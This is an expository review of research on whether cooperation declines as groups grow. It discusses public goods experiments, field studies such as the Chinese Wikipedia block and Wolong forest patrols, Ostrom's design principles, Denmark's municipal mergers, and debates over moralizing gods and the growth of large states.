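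Markets and religion may help to explain such differences in the treatment of strangers. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) compared how people in 15 societies divided money with anonymous partners. People in societies that bought a larger share of their food tended to divide the money more equally. Followers of world religions such as Christianity and Islam also tended to make fairer offers, though not in every game. People in larger communities were more willing to punish unfair offers, which fits the argument that people rely more on enforcement as groups grow.

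These are correlations, and fair-minded people might be more likely to take up trade. Hruschka and Henrich report that across two projects, covering 24 societies, the link with markets held after researchers accounted for wealth, education and community size. They also cite a study of 57 Ethiopian communities whose members were tied to their land, which suggested that the link did not arise because fair-minded people moved closer to markets. But neither result shows that markets make people treat outsiders as well as they treat insiders, because the games measured fairness to an anonymous partner, not differences in how people treat the two groups.

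Studies disagree on whether institutional quality is associated with less favouritism toward one's own group. Hruschka and Henrich found less favouritism in countries with more effective government and greater material security, but Romano and colleagues found no such relationship in their game. Cappelen and colleagues found more universalism in countries with historically looser kinship ties, a larger share of Christians and less reliance on irrigation, which requires neighbours to work together. Richer countries were slightly less universalist, contrary to what some cultural psychologists had expected.

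### Whether variation rules out an evolved limit

Hruschka and Henrich describe a large shift in how the Iban of Borneo treat outsiders, which would be unlikely within a few generations if concern for outsiders had a fixed limit. In the nineteenth century, the Iban lived in longhouses of 100 to 200 people and took the heads of outsiders, but considered killing a fellow group member a crime comparable to incest. Colonial and later state authorities banned headhunting by force. Violence has occasionally flared up again, but many Iban now work alongside former enemies and identify as Malaysian as well as Iban. Two centuries is too short for genetic change to explain this shift.

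Survey evidence also links democracy to universalism. Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups within countries and found that people who had lived longer under democracy were more universalist than their country and age would predict, but this result disappears without the correction for reversed answers. They also found that migrants from more democratic countries were more universalist than other migrants to the same country, which suggests that experience in the home country has a lasting effect.

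Evolution could still have produced the tendency to favour one's own group, while experience determines which group that is. Hruschka and Henrich cite evidence that infants and young children in several societies prefer to learn from people who share their dialect or style of dress. Nations are too recent for natural selection to have favoured loyalty to them in particular, yet *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* concludes from the 42-nation results that people can favour their own nation whether it is a superpower or a fragile state.

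Finding the bias in all 42 nations does not prove that it is inherited, because children in all of them grow up in states with borders, flags and national news. An inherited bias could also vary from place to place, since the same rule can lead to different behaviour in different conditions, as it seems to have done in Colombia. For example, an inherited tendency to cooperate with people who are likely to reciprocate could produce narrow loyalties in a lawless region and wider ones where courts enforce contracts between strangers.

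The evidence therefore counts more strongly against a fixed boundary than against an evolved bias towards one's own group. The mismatch hypothesis could explain failures of government only if this modest average bias were large enough to undermine cooperation even where laws are enforced, trade is routine and groups do not feel threatened.

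## Laboratory experiments on group size and cooperation

Cooperation could also fail in large groups without any bias against outsiders, because each person's contribution makes less difference. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group get so little back from their own contributions that hardly anyone will help provide a shared good unless compelled or separately rewarded. If he is right, voluntary effort has little chance of solving climate change, as Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues point out in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*.

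Some experiments have found that larger groups cooperate less than smaller ones, while others have found that they cooperate more or about as much, or that middle-sized groups cooperate most. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers held the multiplier constant as group size changed, while others held the contributor's return constant.

### Separating group size from the return

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had groups of 4 and 10 play with a return of either 0.30 or 0.75 per token. The table gives the multiplier in each case:

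| | Return of 0.30 | Return of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 players | Multiplier 1.2 | Multiplier 3 |
| 10 players | Multiplier 3 | Multiplier 7.5 |

Comparing the two figures in a column shows the effect of a larger group when the return stays the same. Comparing 4 players at 0.75 with 10 players at 0.30 shows the effect when the multiplier stays the same and the return falls. Larger groups provided the good less efficiently when the return fell, as Olson would expect. When the return stayed the same, group size made no reliable difference, and if anything groups of ten gave slightly more.

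Isaac and Walker, now with Arlington Williams, extended the experiment to groups of 40 and 100. Paying so many people was expensive, so most of the 1,908 students played for extra credit in their economics courses, in rounds that lasted several days. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) report in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* that at a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, size made no discernible difference. Some students missed rounds, which counted as giving nothing, but three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session gave even more than those playing for credit.

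Isaac and colleagues suggest that players consider how much others must give for a contribution to pay off. A player who gives one token at a return of 0.30 loses 0.70 and needs about 2.3 tokens from the others to recover it. That is 0.78 tokens from each of the other three players in a group of 4, but only 0.02 each in a group of 100. To test the idea, they lowered the return in groups of 40 to 0.03, so that each of the others had to give 0.83 tokens. Contributions then fell substantially over the ten rounds.

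Shank, Kashima and colleagues (2015), in *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, made the comparison more directly by having 390 people play 31 rounds in pairs or in groups of five. The groups of five had either the same multiplier or the same return as the pairs. The table shows how often people contributed.

| | Pairs | Groups of five, same multiplier | Groups of five, same return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower benefit (multiplier 1.2 in pairs) | 35% | 16% | 60% |
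| Higher benefit (multiplier 1.6 in pairs) | 63% | 24% | 61% |

Depending on the rules, adding three people cut cooperation by more than half, raised it or left it unchanged. The fall from 35% to 16% narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers compared whole groups, but the fall from 63% to 24% was clear.

### Large groups with small returns

With a hundred players, a return of 0.30 per token is a weak test of Olson's argument, which concerned returns close to zero. The contributor gets back nearly a third of each token, and the group as a whole receives 30 tokens for each one contributed, a return few real public goods could match.

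Weimann and colleagues tested such returns by linking laboratories at four German universities so that 100 students could play at once. The 5,160 participants played in groups of 8 to 100, and each received €1.20 in each of ten rounds. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 contributed 22.8% of their money on average, which was not significantly less than the 26.9% in groups of 8 with a return of 0.25. Weimann and colleagues therefore rejected Olson's prediction.

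That comparison favours the large groups, however, because their multiplier was 4 and that of the small groups was 2. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 also had a multiplier of 2, and they contributed only half as much as the groups of 8. Sorting the results by multiplier makes the effect of size easier to see:

| Multiplier | Players | Return | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 | 0.06 | 12.0% |
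| 1.2 | 30 | 0.04 | 10.3% |
| 1.2 | 60 | 0.02 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 13.4% |
| 2.4 | 40 | 0.06 | 19.0% |
| 2.4 | 60 | 0.04 | 20.2% |
| 3.6 | 30 | 0.12 | 25.6% |
| 3.6 | 60 | 0.06 | 26.0% |

Among groups of 20 to 60 with the same multiplier, size made almost no difference, and only the groups of 8 differed much from the rest. Shank and colleagues describe a similar result by Toshio Yamagishi, who kept the multiplier constant in groups of 2 to 501 people. Cooperation fell as groups grew, but mainly among groups of fewer than ten. If this is typical, the advantage of small groups disappears long before Dunbar's 150, and dividing a large state into smaller ones would do little to restore it.

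Weimann and colleagues prefer a different predictor, the gap between the return and the lowest return at which contributing benefits the group as a whole (1 divided by the number of players). They think a wider gap makes the advantage of cooperating more obvious. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 and groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 both had a gap of 0.01 and contributed similar amounts. In most of their analyses, the gap fitted the data better than the multiplier did.

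Contributions declined in groups of every size. In groups of 100 with a return of 0.04, they fell from 39% in the first round to 8% in the last, and in groups of 8 from 42% to 13%. Small groups may have done better partly because a player in a group of eight can hope to encourage the others to contribute. Longer games give this idea some support. When Isaac and colleagues had experienced players in groups of ten play 40 or 60 rounds instead of ten, the players began by contributing more than half of their tokens, and contributions declined slowly, as they would if people gave more while they still had time to influence others.

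### Single decisions

Repeated games mix the effect of group size with players' reactions to one another. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, avoided this by having Americans recruited online make a single decision about 10 cents. In a public goods game with a return of 0.5, people in groups of 4 gave 39% of their money on average, and people in groups of 40 gave 69%. The share who gave nothing fell from 48% to 21%.

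The second experiment was an N-person prisoner's dilemma in which each player either kept 10 cents or gave them up so that the other players would share 30 cents. In a pair, the partner received all 30 cents, while in a group of 11, each of the other ten received 3 cents. Cooperation fell from 41% in pairs to 26% in the larger groups, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

Barcelo and Capraro concluded that the "pure" effect of group size is negative, because cooperation fell in larger groups when the cost of helping and the total benefit stayed the same. Isaac and Walker found no pure effect, but they held the return to each person constant instead, so the two conclusions are compatible.

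By the earlier calculation, contributing to the public good in the group of 40 is worthwhile to anyone who values every other player's gain at more than about 3% of their own. Yet a fifth of those in the larger groups gave nothing. This suggests that they either cared almost nothing about the other players or did not multiply their concern by the number of people who would benefit. The second explanation would fit the earlier finding that donors offered about $3 whether one child or eight needed help.

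### When enough people have contributed

Many goods stop improving once enough people contribute. Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, give the example of a hospital that needs 50 litres of blood after a terror attack and gains nothing from more.

Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, built a game on this principle, partly because studies of real groups, such as those managing forests, had often found that middle-sized ones did best. They assigned 1,195 people to groups of 12 different sizes, from 3 to 100. Each person joined either team A or team B. Each of the first ten members of A added 5 cents to everyone's bonus, and any further members added nothing. Every member of A received 10 cents less than members of B.

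The share of participants joining A, the cooperative choice, rose by about 1.9 percentage points for each additional group member up to a group size of 15, then fell by about 0.18 points per member up to 100. Capraro and Barcelo chose 15 as the dividing line after seeing that cooperation peaked there, which makes a rise and fall easier to find. A standard test for a curve was not significant. Pereda and colleagues suspect that the result for groups of 15 was a fluke and that the true peak may be broader and nearer 25.

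Larger groups in this game can succeed even as the share of cooperators falls, because a group of 100 needs only one member in ten to join A, while a group of 10 needs everyone. Some people in the larger groups may have kept their money because they reasonably expected enough others to join.

Pereda and colleagues repeated the game with the same people in groups of different sizes. Of the 200 Spanish volunteers they recruited, 163 came to the first session and 107 completed all eight, which were held every two weeks. The benefit stopped growing at 10 cooperators for some participants and at 20 for others, but this difference did not affect cooperation. About half of the participants never cooperated, and about one in ten always did.

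Cooperation was slightly higher in larger groups, with no peak in the middle. The estimated effect implies that the odds of cooperating were about 1.8 times as high in a group of 40 as in a group of 5. But the researchers reduced the group size over the four months, from 40 in the first session to 5 in the last, so the result would look the same if people became less willing to cooperate over time. Of the 12 people who changed their choice only once, eight switched from cooperating to defecting, which either explanation would predict. Participants learned nothing about others' choices until the end, so disappointment with them cannot explain a decline, but boredom or a better understanding of the game could. Starting half of the participants in small groups would have separated the effect of group size from the effect of time.

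### The combined evidence

The best-known meta-analysis of these experiments, Zelmer's *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (2003), pooled 27 of them, with 711 groups. Later papers disagree about what it found on group size. Barcelo and Capraro say it found a moderate positive effect at the 10% level, and Pereda and colleagues call the effect mild and positive, but Shank and colleagues say it found no statistically significant effect.

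These descriptions are consistent if the estimated effect of group size was positive but met only the 10% standard of significance, not the usual 5% standard. If there were no real effect, a result that met the 10% standard would occur by chance up to one time in ten, compared with one in twenty for the 5% standard. Zelmer's list of factors that met the stricter standard includes a higher return, communication between players and staying with the same group throughout, but not group size.

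A later experiment by Diederich and colleagues (2016), *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, also found a modest positive effect of group size. They recruited 1,110 people from the general population instead of students, and had them play in groups of 10, 40 and 100. Groups ten times as large were about 10% more efficient. According to Weimann and colleagues, the return was 0.30 at every size, so the experiment shows what happens when larger groups have far more to gain. It does not contradict Olson, whose argument depended on the return becoming very small.

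### Punishment and reputation in larger groups

The evolutionary models suggest that punishment and reputation become less effective as groups grow. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, tested this online with groups of 4, 20 and 40.

Their first study, with 820 people and neither mechanism, compared the two ways of enlarging a group. With a fixed return of 0.4, people gave about two thirds of their 20 tokens at every group size. With a fixed multiplier of 1.6, people gave an average of 13.6 tokens in groups of 4 but only 11.0 in groups of 20. People in groups of 40 gave 12.7, not significantly less than in groups of 4. Wu and colleagues could not explain why the middle-sized groups gave the least. They suspect that less cooperative people were more likely to drop out of the study when assigned to the largest groups.

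In the second study, 1,132 people chose whether to contribute all of their tokens or none, with the multiplier again fixed at 1.6. Some were told that others would see their choice and then select partners for another task, leaving out anyone nobody chose. Others were told that group members could afterwards pay one token to take three from someone else. The rest decided anonymously. Partner choice and punishment both raised cooperation, and Wu and colleagues concluded that they did so regardless of group size.

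The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for partner choice than for punishment. Partner choice multiplied the odds of contributing by about 2.9 in groups of 4 and 2.4 in groups of 40. The prospect of punishment multiplied them by about 2.8 in groups of 4 but only 1.3 in groups of 40. This drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the study does not establish whether punishment becomes less effective as groups grow.

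By contrast, *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, by Bin Xu, C. Bram Cadsby and colleagues, found that letting players punish one another individually worked in groups of both 4 and 40, and raised efficiency more in groups of 40. However, the experiment held each player's return from a contribution constant, so the larger groups also had more to gain from cooperating. The study by Wu and colleagues is the closer test for goods whose benefit is divided among more people as a group grows.

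### Groups that grow slowly

People sometimes fail to cooperate even when nobody has a reason to free-ride. In a minimum-effort game, each player chooses how hard to work, and everyone's pay depends on the lowest effort in the group. If all the others work hard, a player earns the most by doing the same. But players who doubt that the others will work hard do less themselves, because effort beyond the minimum is wasted. If each player independently has a 90% chance of choosing high effort, everyone does so 81% of the time in a pair but only 28% of the time in a group of twelve.

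Roberto Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, showed that coordination depends on a group's history as well as its size. Groups that started large did not coordinate on high effort. But when Weber started with pairs, who coordinate easily, and gradually added newcomers who knew what the group had done before, some groups kept working hard as they grew large. The newcomers had reason to expect high effort from the others, and by working hard themselves they met the others' expectations.

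Most experiments on group size use newly assembled groups of strangers who must decide immediately, so they miss any such benefit of growing slowly. Weber's result applies more to coordination than to paying taxes or protecting the climate. In a minimum-effort game, nobody gains by doing less once everyone works hard. Taxes and climate protection are more like a public goods game, in which each player can always earn more by giving less, however well the group has cooperated.

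### What anonymous games cannot show

The online studies used tiny sums. In the first study by Wu and colleagues, each token bought a 0.05% chance of winning $2, so keeping all 20 tokens was worth about 2 cents. In the condition with 40 players and a multiplier of 1.6, people gave 64% of their tokens. German students who played with the same group size and multiplier for €1.20 a round gave 35% in the first round. The difference may be due to the money, but the online players, who were American, were also older and made one decision instead of ten.

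The large online groups also existed mainly as numbers on a screen. Barcelo and Capraro, like Wu and colleagues, put participants into groups only after they had made their decisions, in order to calculate the payments. This is a reasonable way to test how people respond to being told that 39 others are involved, but it cannot show what happens when people get to know one another, argue, choose leaders or divide up the work. The Hutterites Dunbar describes say they split their communities because peer pressure stops working in larger ones, but even a group of four has no such pressure when its members are anonymous strangers. Anonymous games may therefore understate the advantage of small communities.

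The experiments may also understate what large societies can do, because most of these games provide no courts, taxes or officials. But every game does have one reliable institution, the experimenter, who always multiplies the pot, divides it equally and pays what was promised. Citizens who pay taxes have to trust officials to do the same.

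## Group size and cooperation outside the laboratory

In real communities people know their neighbours, choose leaders and make rules, but group size seldom changes without other things changing too. A town that doubles in population usually also becomes richer and more varied. The most useful field studies therefore look at groups whose size an outside authority set or changed.

### The blocking of Chinese Wikipedia

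Volunteers write the Chinese-language Wikipedia, and one person can read it without leaving less for others. In October 2005 the authorities in mainland China blocked the site for about a year. Editors in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still use it, but they lost many of their readers and fellow editors.

Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that these editors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. Olson's argument suggests that they should have written at least as much as before, because they could no longer leave the work to so many others. Zhang and Zhu argue that editors enjoy having an audience and colleagues, and that this reward shrinks with the group. The editors who seemed to value the social side of the site most also cut back most.

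Concern for readers could have had a similar effect, since an article does less good in total when fewer people read it. The block also removed much of the material that editors correct and extend, and it may have made them doubt the site's future. The study therefore gives good evidence that a larger group can encourage contributions, but weaker evidence about why.

### Forest patrols in Wolong

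Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, China, is home to about a tenth of the world's wild giant pandas and about 4,900 people. In 2001 the reserve's administration began paying households to guard its forest against illegal logging. It assigned each parcel of forest to a group of one to sixteen households, which could not choose their parcel or partners. If inspectors found illegal logging on a parcel, every household in the group lost part of its payment, unless the group had reported the culprit.

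Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, surveyed 156 of these households and compared satellite maps of 151 parcels from 2001 and 2007. Households in groups of eight or nine spent the most labour on patrols, about 9.2 days each per year. Forest cover also grew most on parcels shared by nine households, by 15.8% from 2001 to 2007. The fitted curve implies gains of about 10% for a parcel guarded by one household or by sixteen.

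Yang and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects of size. In a larger group it is easier to shirk unnoticed, but more people can enforce the rules, and shirkers risk falling out with more neighbours. In a survey of 113 households that shared a parcel, each additional household raised the probability of free-riding by 15% and strengthened enforcement within the group by 10%. Strong enforcement reduced free-riding by 52%.

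Multiplying the last two figures suggests that the extra enforcement offsets only about a third of the extra free-riding, and that this share would be the same in a group of three as in a group of fifteen. The estimates are evidence that both effects exist. But effort can peak in groups of nine only if the balance between them changes as the group grows, which the calculation did not measure.

The administration assigned groups non-randomly, giving distant parcels to larger groups and paying them slightly more. Yang and colleagues found that neither distance nor payment could explain a rise followed by a fall, because effort changed steadily with both. But the result for forest cover only just reached statistical significance, and few parcels had more than a dozen households.

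Villages in the Indian Himalayas, whose sizes nobody assigned, show a similar pattern. *Group Size and Collective Action* reports that, in a sample of 21 villages, medium-sized ones were much better than small or large ones at organising patrols of their community forests. Small villages have few households to share a guard's wages, and large ones have more trouble getting everyone to pay. The best size should therefore depend on the task and its cost. Nine households suited a parcel in Wolong, where a well-funded administration also inspected the forest, but nothing suggests that nine would suit a fishery or a school.

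### Cooperation in Honduran villages

*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports on a public goods game played by 2,591 people in 134 isolated villages in western Honduras. They played ten rounds in fixed groups of five, knowing that the others came from their village but not who they were. Each player received 12 lempiras per round, and the researchers doubled whatever players put into the pot. A session paid between 98 and 290 lempiras, roughly two to six days' cash income, so these players had far more at stake than the Americans who played online for cents.

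Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, much as in other repeated games. Some players kept giving around 9 lempiras and others kept giving around 4. Of the players who began above the average, 31% finished below it, while only 18% of those who began below it finished above.

A village had a 50% chance of finishing with high cooperation when about 60% of its players gave more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round. Papamichalis and colleagues interpret this as a tipping point, at which early generosity encourages more generosity. But even if players didn't influence each other, villages with many generous players in the first round would tend to have many in the last, because the players were the same people.

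To isolate group members' influence on one another, the researchers used statistical methods that exploit the groups' random make-up and earlier contributions. They estimated that when the rest of the group gave one lempira more, a player gave about one more in the next round. A simpler model of the same data showed almost no such effect. Another result in the paper also fits poorly with a tipping point. On average, players who gave less than 5.75 lempiras raised their contributions and those who gave more reduced them, which moves people towards the middle rather than apart.

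Every group had five players, so the experiment cannot show how the size of the group sharing a good affects cooperation, but it does provide evidence about the size of the surrounding community. The villages' social networks ranged from 54 to 668 people, a range that includes Dunbar's 150, and network size did not predict whether people ended up giving a lot or a little. Players with more friends gave slightly more, about 0.03 lempiras per friend. Papamichalis and colleagues also found that most of the unexplained variation was between individuals, with little between villages.

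### Ostrom's design principles

Players in the Honduras games could not make rules, but real villages often do, especially for common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. These resources are hard to fence off, and one person's use leaves less for others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of communities that had managed such a resource successfully for a long time, some of them for centuries. Until the 1980s many scholars had assumed that users would ruin a shared resource unless the state or a private owner took charge. The communities' specific rules differed too much to copy, but in *Governing the Commons* (1990) Ostrom identified eight features that the successful cases tended to share.

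Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked these features against 77 cases that other researchers had described. They split three of the principles in two, so the table below has eleven rows. The totals differ between rows because many descriptions did not mention every principle.

| No. | Principle | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
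|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1 | The resource itself has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2 | Rules on use fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2 | Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4 | Monitors watch the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
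| 4 | The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5 | Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6 | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7 | Outside authorities accept the users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8 | Larger systems are organised in nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

All eleven features were more common in successes than in failures. The differences were clearest for monitors who answer to the users and benefits that match contributions. Two forests in Nepal illustrate why accountability matters. In one, households paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no say over their work, and overuse was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

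Of the principles, nested layers distinguish successes from failures least well, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This matters for anyone who wants to apply the principles to a whole country, because nesting deals most directly with scale.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Cox and colleagues relied on studies by researchers who already knew whether a community had succeeded, which may have influenced which rules they noticed. Causation can also run in reverse. In a study of 95 forests in India, forests with a guard were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after their forest had begun to deteriorate. Critics add that the principles can be too rigid. Herding groups in the Sahel, for example, negotiate access to overlapping pastures as they need it, and a Zimbabwean community preferred to spend time reaching consensus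 rather than impose penalties.

The principles may also work only in combination. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases and counted a case as successful only if the resource had not deteriorated and the users had avoided serious conflict. Successful communities averaged 8.7 of the eleven features and unsuccessful ones 4.3. Every community with ten or eleven features succeeded. The features that mattered depended partly on the resource. Clear rules about who may use the resource were important for fish that move around, and monitoring was more important for forests and irrigation canals. Baggio and colleagues had complete information on only 27 cases. They also drew on the same case studies as Cox and colleagues, so their result is not an independent confirmation.

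Ostrom's communities show that people can cooperate without a state directing them, by using monitors, penalties and ways of settling disputes. Few of these arrangements require users to feel much for one another. But Ostrom limited the original cases to resources within one country that served between 50 and 15,000 people. The upper limit is a hundred times Dunbar's number, yet a modern state may be a thousand times larger than that.

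### Denmark's municipal mergers

Evidence on size from modern government is harder to interpret, because people choose where to live and towns have some control over their size. Comparisons of small and large towns therefore mix the effects of these choices with the effects of size. People who enjoy local politics may move to small towns, where it is easier to take part, which would make small towns look better at encouraging participation than they are. Towns in financial trouble may merge with their neighbours, which would make large towns look badly run.

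Denmark provided a better test in 2007, when the national government reduced the number of municipalities from 271 to 98 by merging 239 of them. The average municipal population rose from about 20,000 to about 55,000. Because the national government imposed the change, researchers could compare the merged municipalities with the 32 unmerged ones before and after it.

Suppose that people's sense of political influence, on a scale of 0 to 10, fell from 6.0 to 5.3 in merged municipalities and from 6.0 to 5.8 in unmerged ones. The estimated effect of merging is a fall of 0.5 points, which is the 0.7-point fall in merged municipalities minus the 0.2-point fall in unmerged ones. This method, called difference in differences, does not require the two groups to start at the same level, but it assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the mergers.

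The assumption is plausible but not certain. Most of the 32 unmerged municipalities were already large enough to meet the government's requirements, so they differed from the rest in more than their exemption. The government also let municipalities negotiate over whom they merged with. *Redrawing the map*, an account of how Denmark carried out the reform, suggests that some residents' opinion of their new municipality probably depends on which neighbours their old one joined. Small municipalities therefore had much less choice about whether to change than about how.

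In *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy*, Lassen and Serritzlew (2011) found that larger municipal size substantially reduced internal political efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to understand and take part in politics. This supports the old argument that democracy works better in small places, since people who think they cannot influence politics have less reason to try.

However, Kjær and Houlberg conclude in *Democratic recovery after municipal reforms* that the negative effects of the mergers did not last. The merged municipalities remained large, so an effect of size should have persisted. A recovery therefore suggests that much of the damage came from the upheaval, as people lost familiar councillors and had to learn how a new administration worked. Mergers can also move the town hall further away, which could make people feel remote from their government regardless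 of the municipality's population.

In *Size, Democracy, and the Economic Costs of Running the Political System*, Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew (2014) found that the mergers produced considerable savings per head in administration. But administration is a small part of what a Danish municipality does, compared with schools, childcare and care for the elderly. In a broader study, *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Policy Expenditure* (2016), the same researchers and Daniel Treisman found that size made no difference to spending on most services, and that savings in some areas were offset by higher costs in others, leaving an overall effect of approximately zero.

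Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew (2021) point out in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Effectiveness* that most studies had measured only costs, so researchers knew almost nothing about how size affects the quality of local services. Quality could differ even where spending was the same.

These results give the mismatch hypothesis little support. But even the smallest Danish municipalities were already much larger than a band, so any harm from outgrowing face-to-face groups would have happened long before the 2007 reform. The reform is therefore better evidence on whether to merge municipalities than on whether people can govern themselves in groups of more than 150.

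### Explanations for very large societies

Danish municipalities also depend on a national state that collects taxes and enforces the law. Researchers disagree about how such states arose from communities where people could watch one another. The main explanations are that people devised institutions, that competition between groups spread cooperative customs, that war favoured large societies, and that belief in moralising gods made strangers trustworthy.

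Powers and Lehmann favour an explanation based on institutions that individuals devise. Farmers who need an irrigation canal, for example, can agree to fine anyone who does not help dig it. The fine makes digging worthwhile even for a selfish farmer. The canal produces more food, the population grows, and the larger community can support officials to run a larger canal. Cooperation and group size can then increase together, without any change in how much people care about strangers.

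Making rules is itself work that benefits everyone, so people may leave it to others. Agreeing on a fine once may take much less effort than digging every year, which partly answers this problem. A harder problem is that rules do not always come from agreement among equals. A ruler can impose a tax that pays for the soldiers who collect it, and the resulting society may be large and orderly even though most of its members would have preferred different rules.

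Cultural group selection can spread customs that help groups cooperate, even if nobody understands why they work. Groups with such customs may grow, absorb other groups or attract imitators. The process requires groups to keep different customs even as people migrate and marry between them. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, questioned 759 people from nine clans in four herding peoples of Kenya. As the theory predicts, people were more willing to cooperate with members of other groups whose norms resembled their own. But people may also trust those who share their norms whether or not group competition produced those norms.

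The process may also be slow. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used records of how often local groups in New Guinea died out to estimate that a single beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. That is fast enough to help explain the growth of states over several millennia, but too slow to explain reforms that take a few years, such as Denmark's. The two explanations are compatible, because people may devise new rules and competition may then determine which survive.

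In Choi and Bowles's simulation, war spread genes for parochial altruism among small bands. In theories about states, war instead favours societies whose institutions can feed, organise and command large armies. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) simulated how military technology and the institutions that hold large states together spread across Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The model reproduced about 65% of the variation in where large states actually appeared.

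A model that fits the data well does not rule out others that would fit equally well. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) compared 17 possible causes of social complexity using Seshat, a databank of coded historical and archaeological evidence about past societies. Productive farming and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry, best predicted later growth in the scale and complexity of societies. War can enlarge a society by conquest as well as by making people cooperate, and the two are hard to tell apart in the databank.

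### Moralising gods and the retracted paper

People who believe in a god who watches them and punishes wrongdoing may feel monitored even where no neighbour or official can see them. In *Big Gods* (2013), the psychologist Ara Norenzayan argued that such beliefs helped strangers trust one another and so helped societies grow. If he is right, belief in moralising gods should have appeared before large societies, or at least spread as they grew.

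Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016), in *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, had 591 people in eight communities divide coins in a game that let them cheat. Those who thought their god knew more and punished more allocated more coins to distant strangers of the same religion. This supports one part of the theory, that such beliefs may lead people to cooperate more widely, though in this test only with fellow believers. It does not show that such beliefs caused ancient states to form.

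In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019), Whitehouse, François and colleagues tested whether moralising gods came before large societies, using Seshat data on 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. In their analysis, moralising gods usually appeared after the largest increases in social complexity, typically in societies that had already reached about a million people. They concluded that such gods might help to sustain large multi-ethnic empires but had not been needed to create large societies.

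The conclusion that moralising gods appeared after societies had grown large depended on how the analysis treated missing evidence. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, showed that 61% of the data points on moralising gods were unknown and that the analysis had counted them as absent. Most of these came from societies of under a million people. If a region's beliefs are unknown before its people begin to write, and a researcher enters "no moralising gods" for every earlier century, the gods will seem to appear with writing. Since writing usually appears when a society is already large, the gods will also seem to appear only after the society has grown.

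When Beheim and colleagues used only the known data, or filled the gaps with standard statistical methods, the result reversed and moralising gods came before the increases in complexity. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in July 2021 but stood by its main conclusion.

The reversed result is also uncertain. Evidence that people feared a god who punished theft, such as an inscription, is easier to find than evidence that they did not. The known data may therefore overrepresent moralising gods, especially among small early societies. If so, dropping the unknown cases or estimating them from the known ones could date the gods' appearance too early, just as treating the gods as absent in those cases could date it too late.

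Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) returned to the question with revised data in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* and again found that moralising beliefs did not drive social complexity. Warfare, supported by farming and herding, seemed to encourage both, which would explain why they tend to occur together. This agrees with the retracted paper on the order of events but explains the correlation differently. Several researchers worked on both studies and built the databank, so a test by others with separately collected evidence would be more convincing.

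Watts, Greenhill and colleagues (2015) used a family tree of languages to reconstruct the history of 96 cultures of the Pacific and Southeast Asia in *Broad supernatural punishment but not moralizing high gods precede the evolution of political complexity in Austronesia*. Belief in some kind of supernatural punishment, such as illness sent by ancestors, tended to come before political complexity, while belief in a single moralising high god did not. Whether moralising religion came before political complexity may therefore depend on what counts as moralising.

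### How far historical data can separate the causes

Researchers can most easily use historical data to test whether a possible cause of a society's growth came before that growth. They check whether the factor's presence in one century predicts growth in the next, after accounting for how large the society already was. A factor that consistently appears after the growth cannot have started it. But many beliefs and customs are far older than the first record of them, and dating errors of a few centuries can reverse the apparent order.

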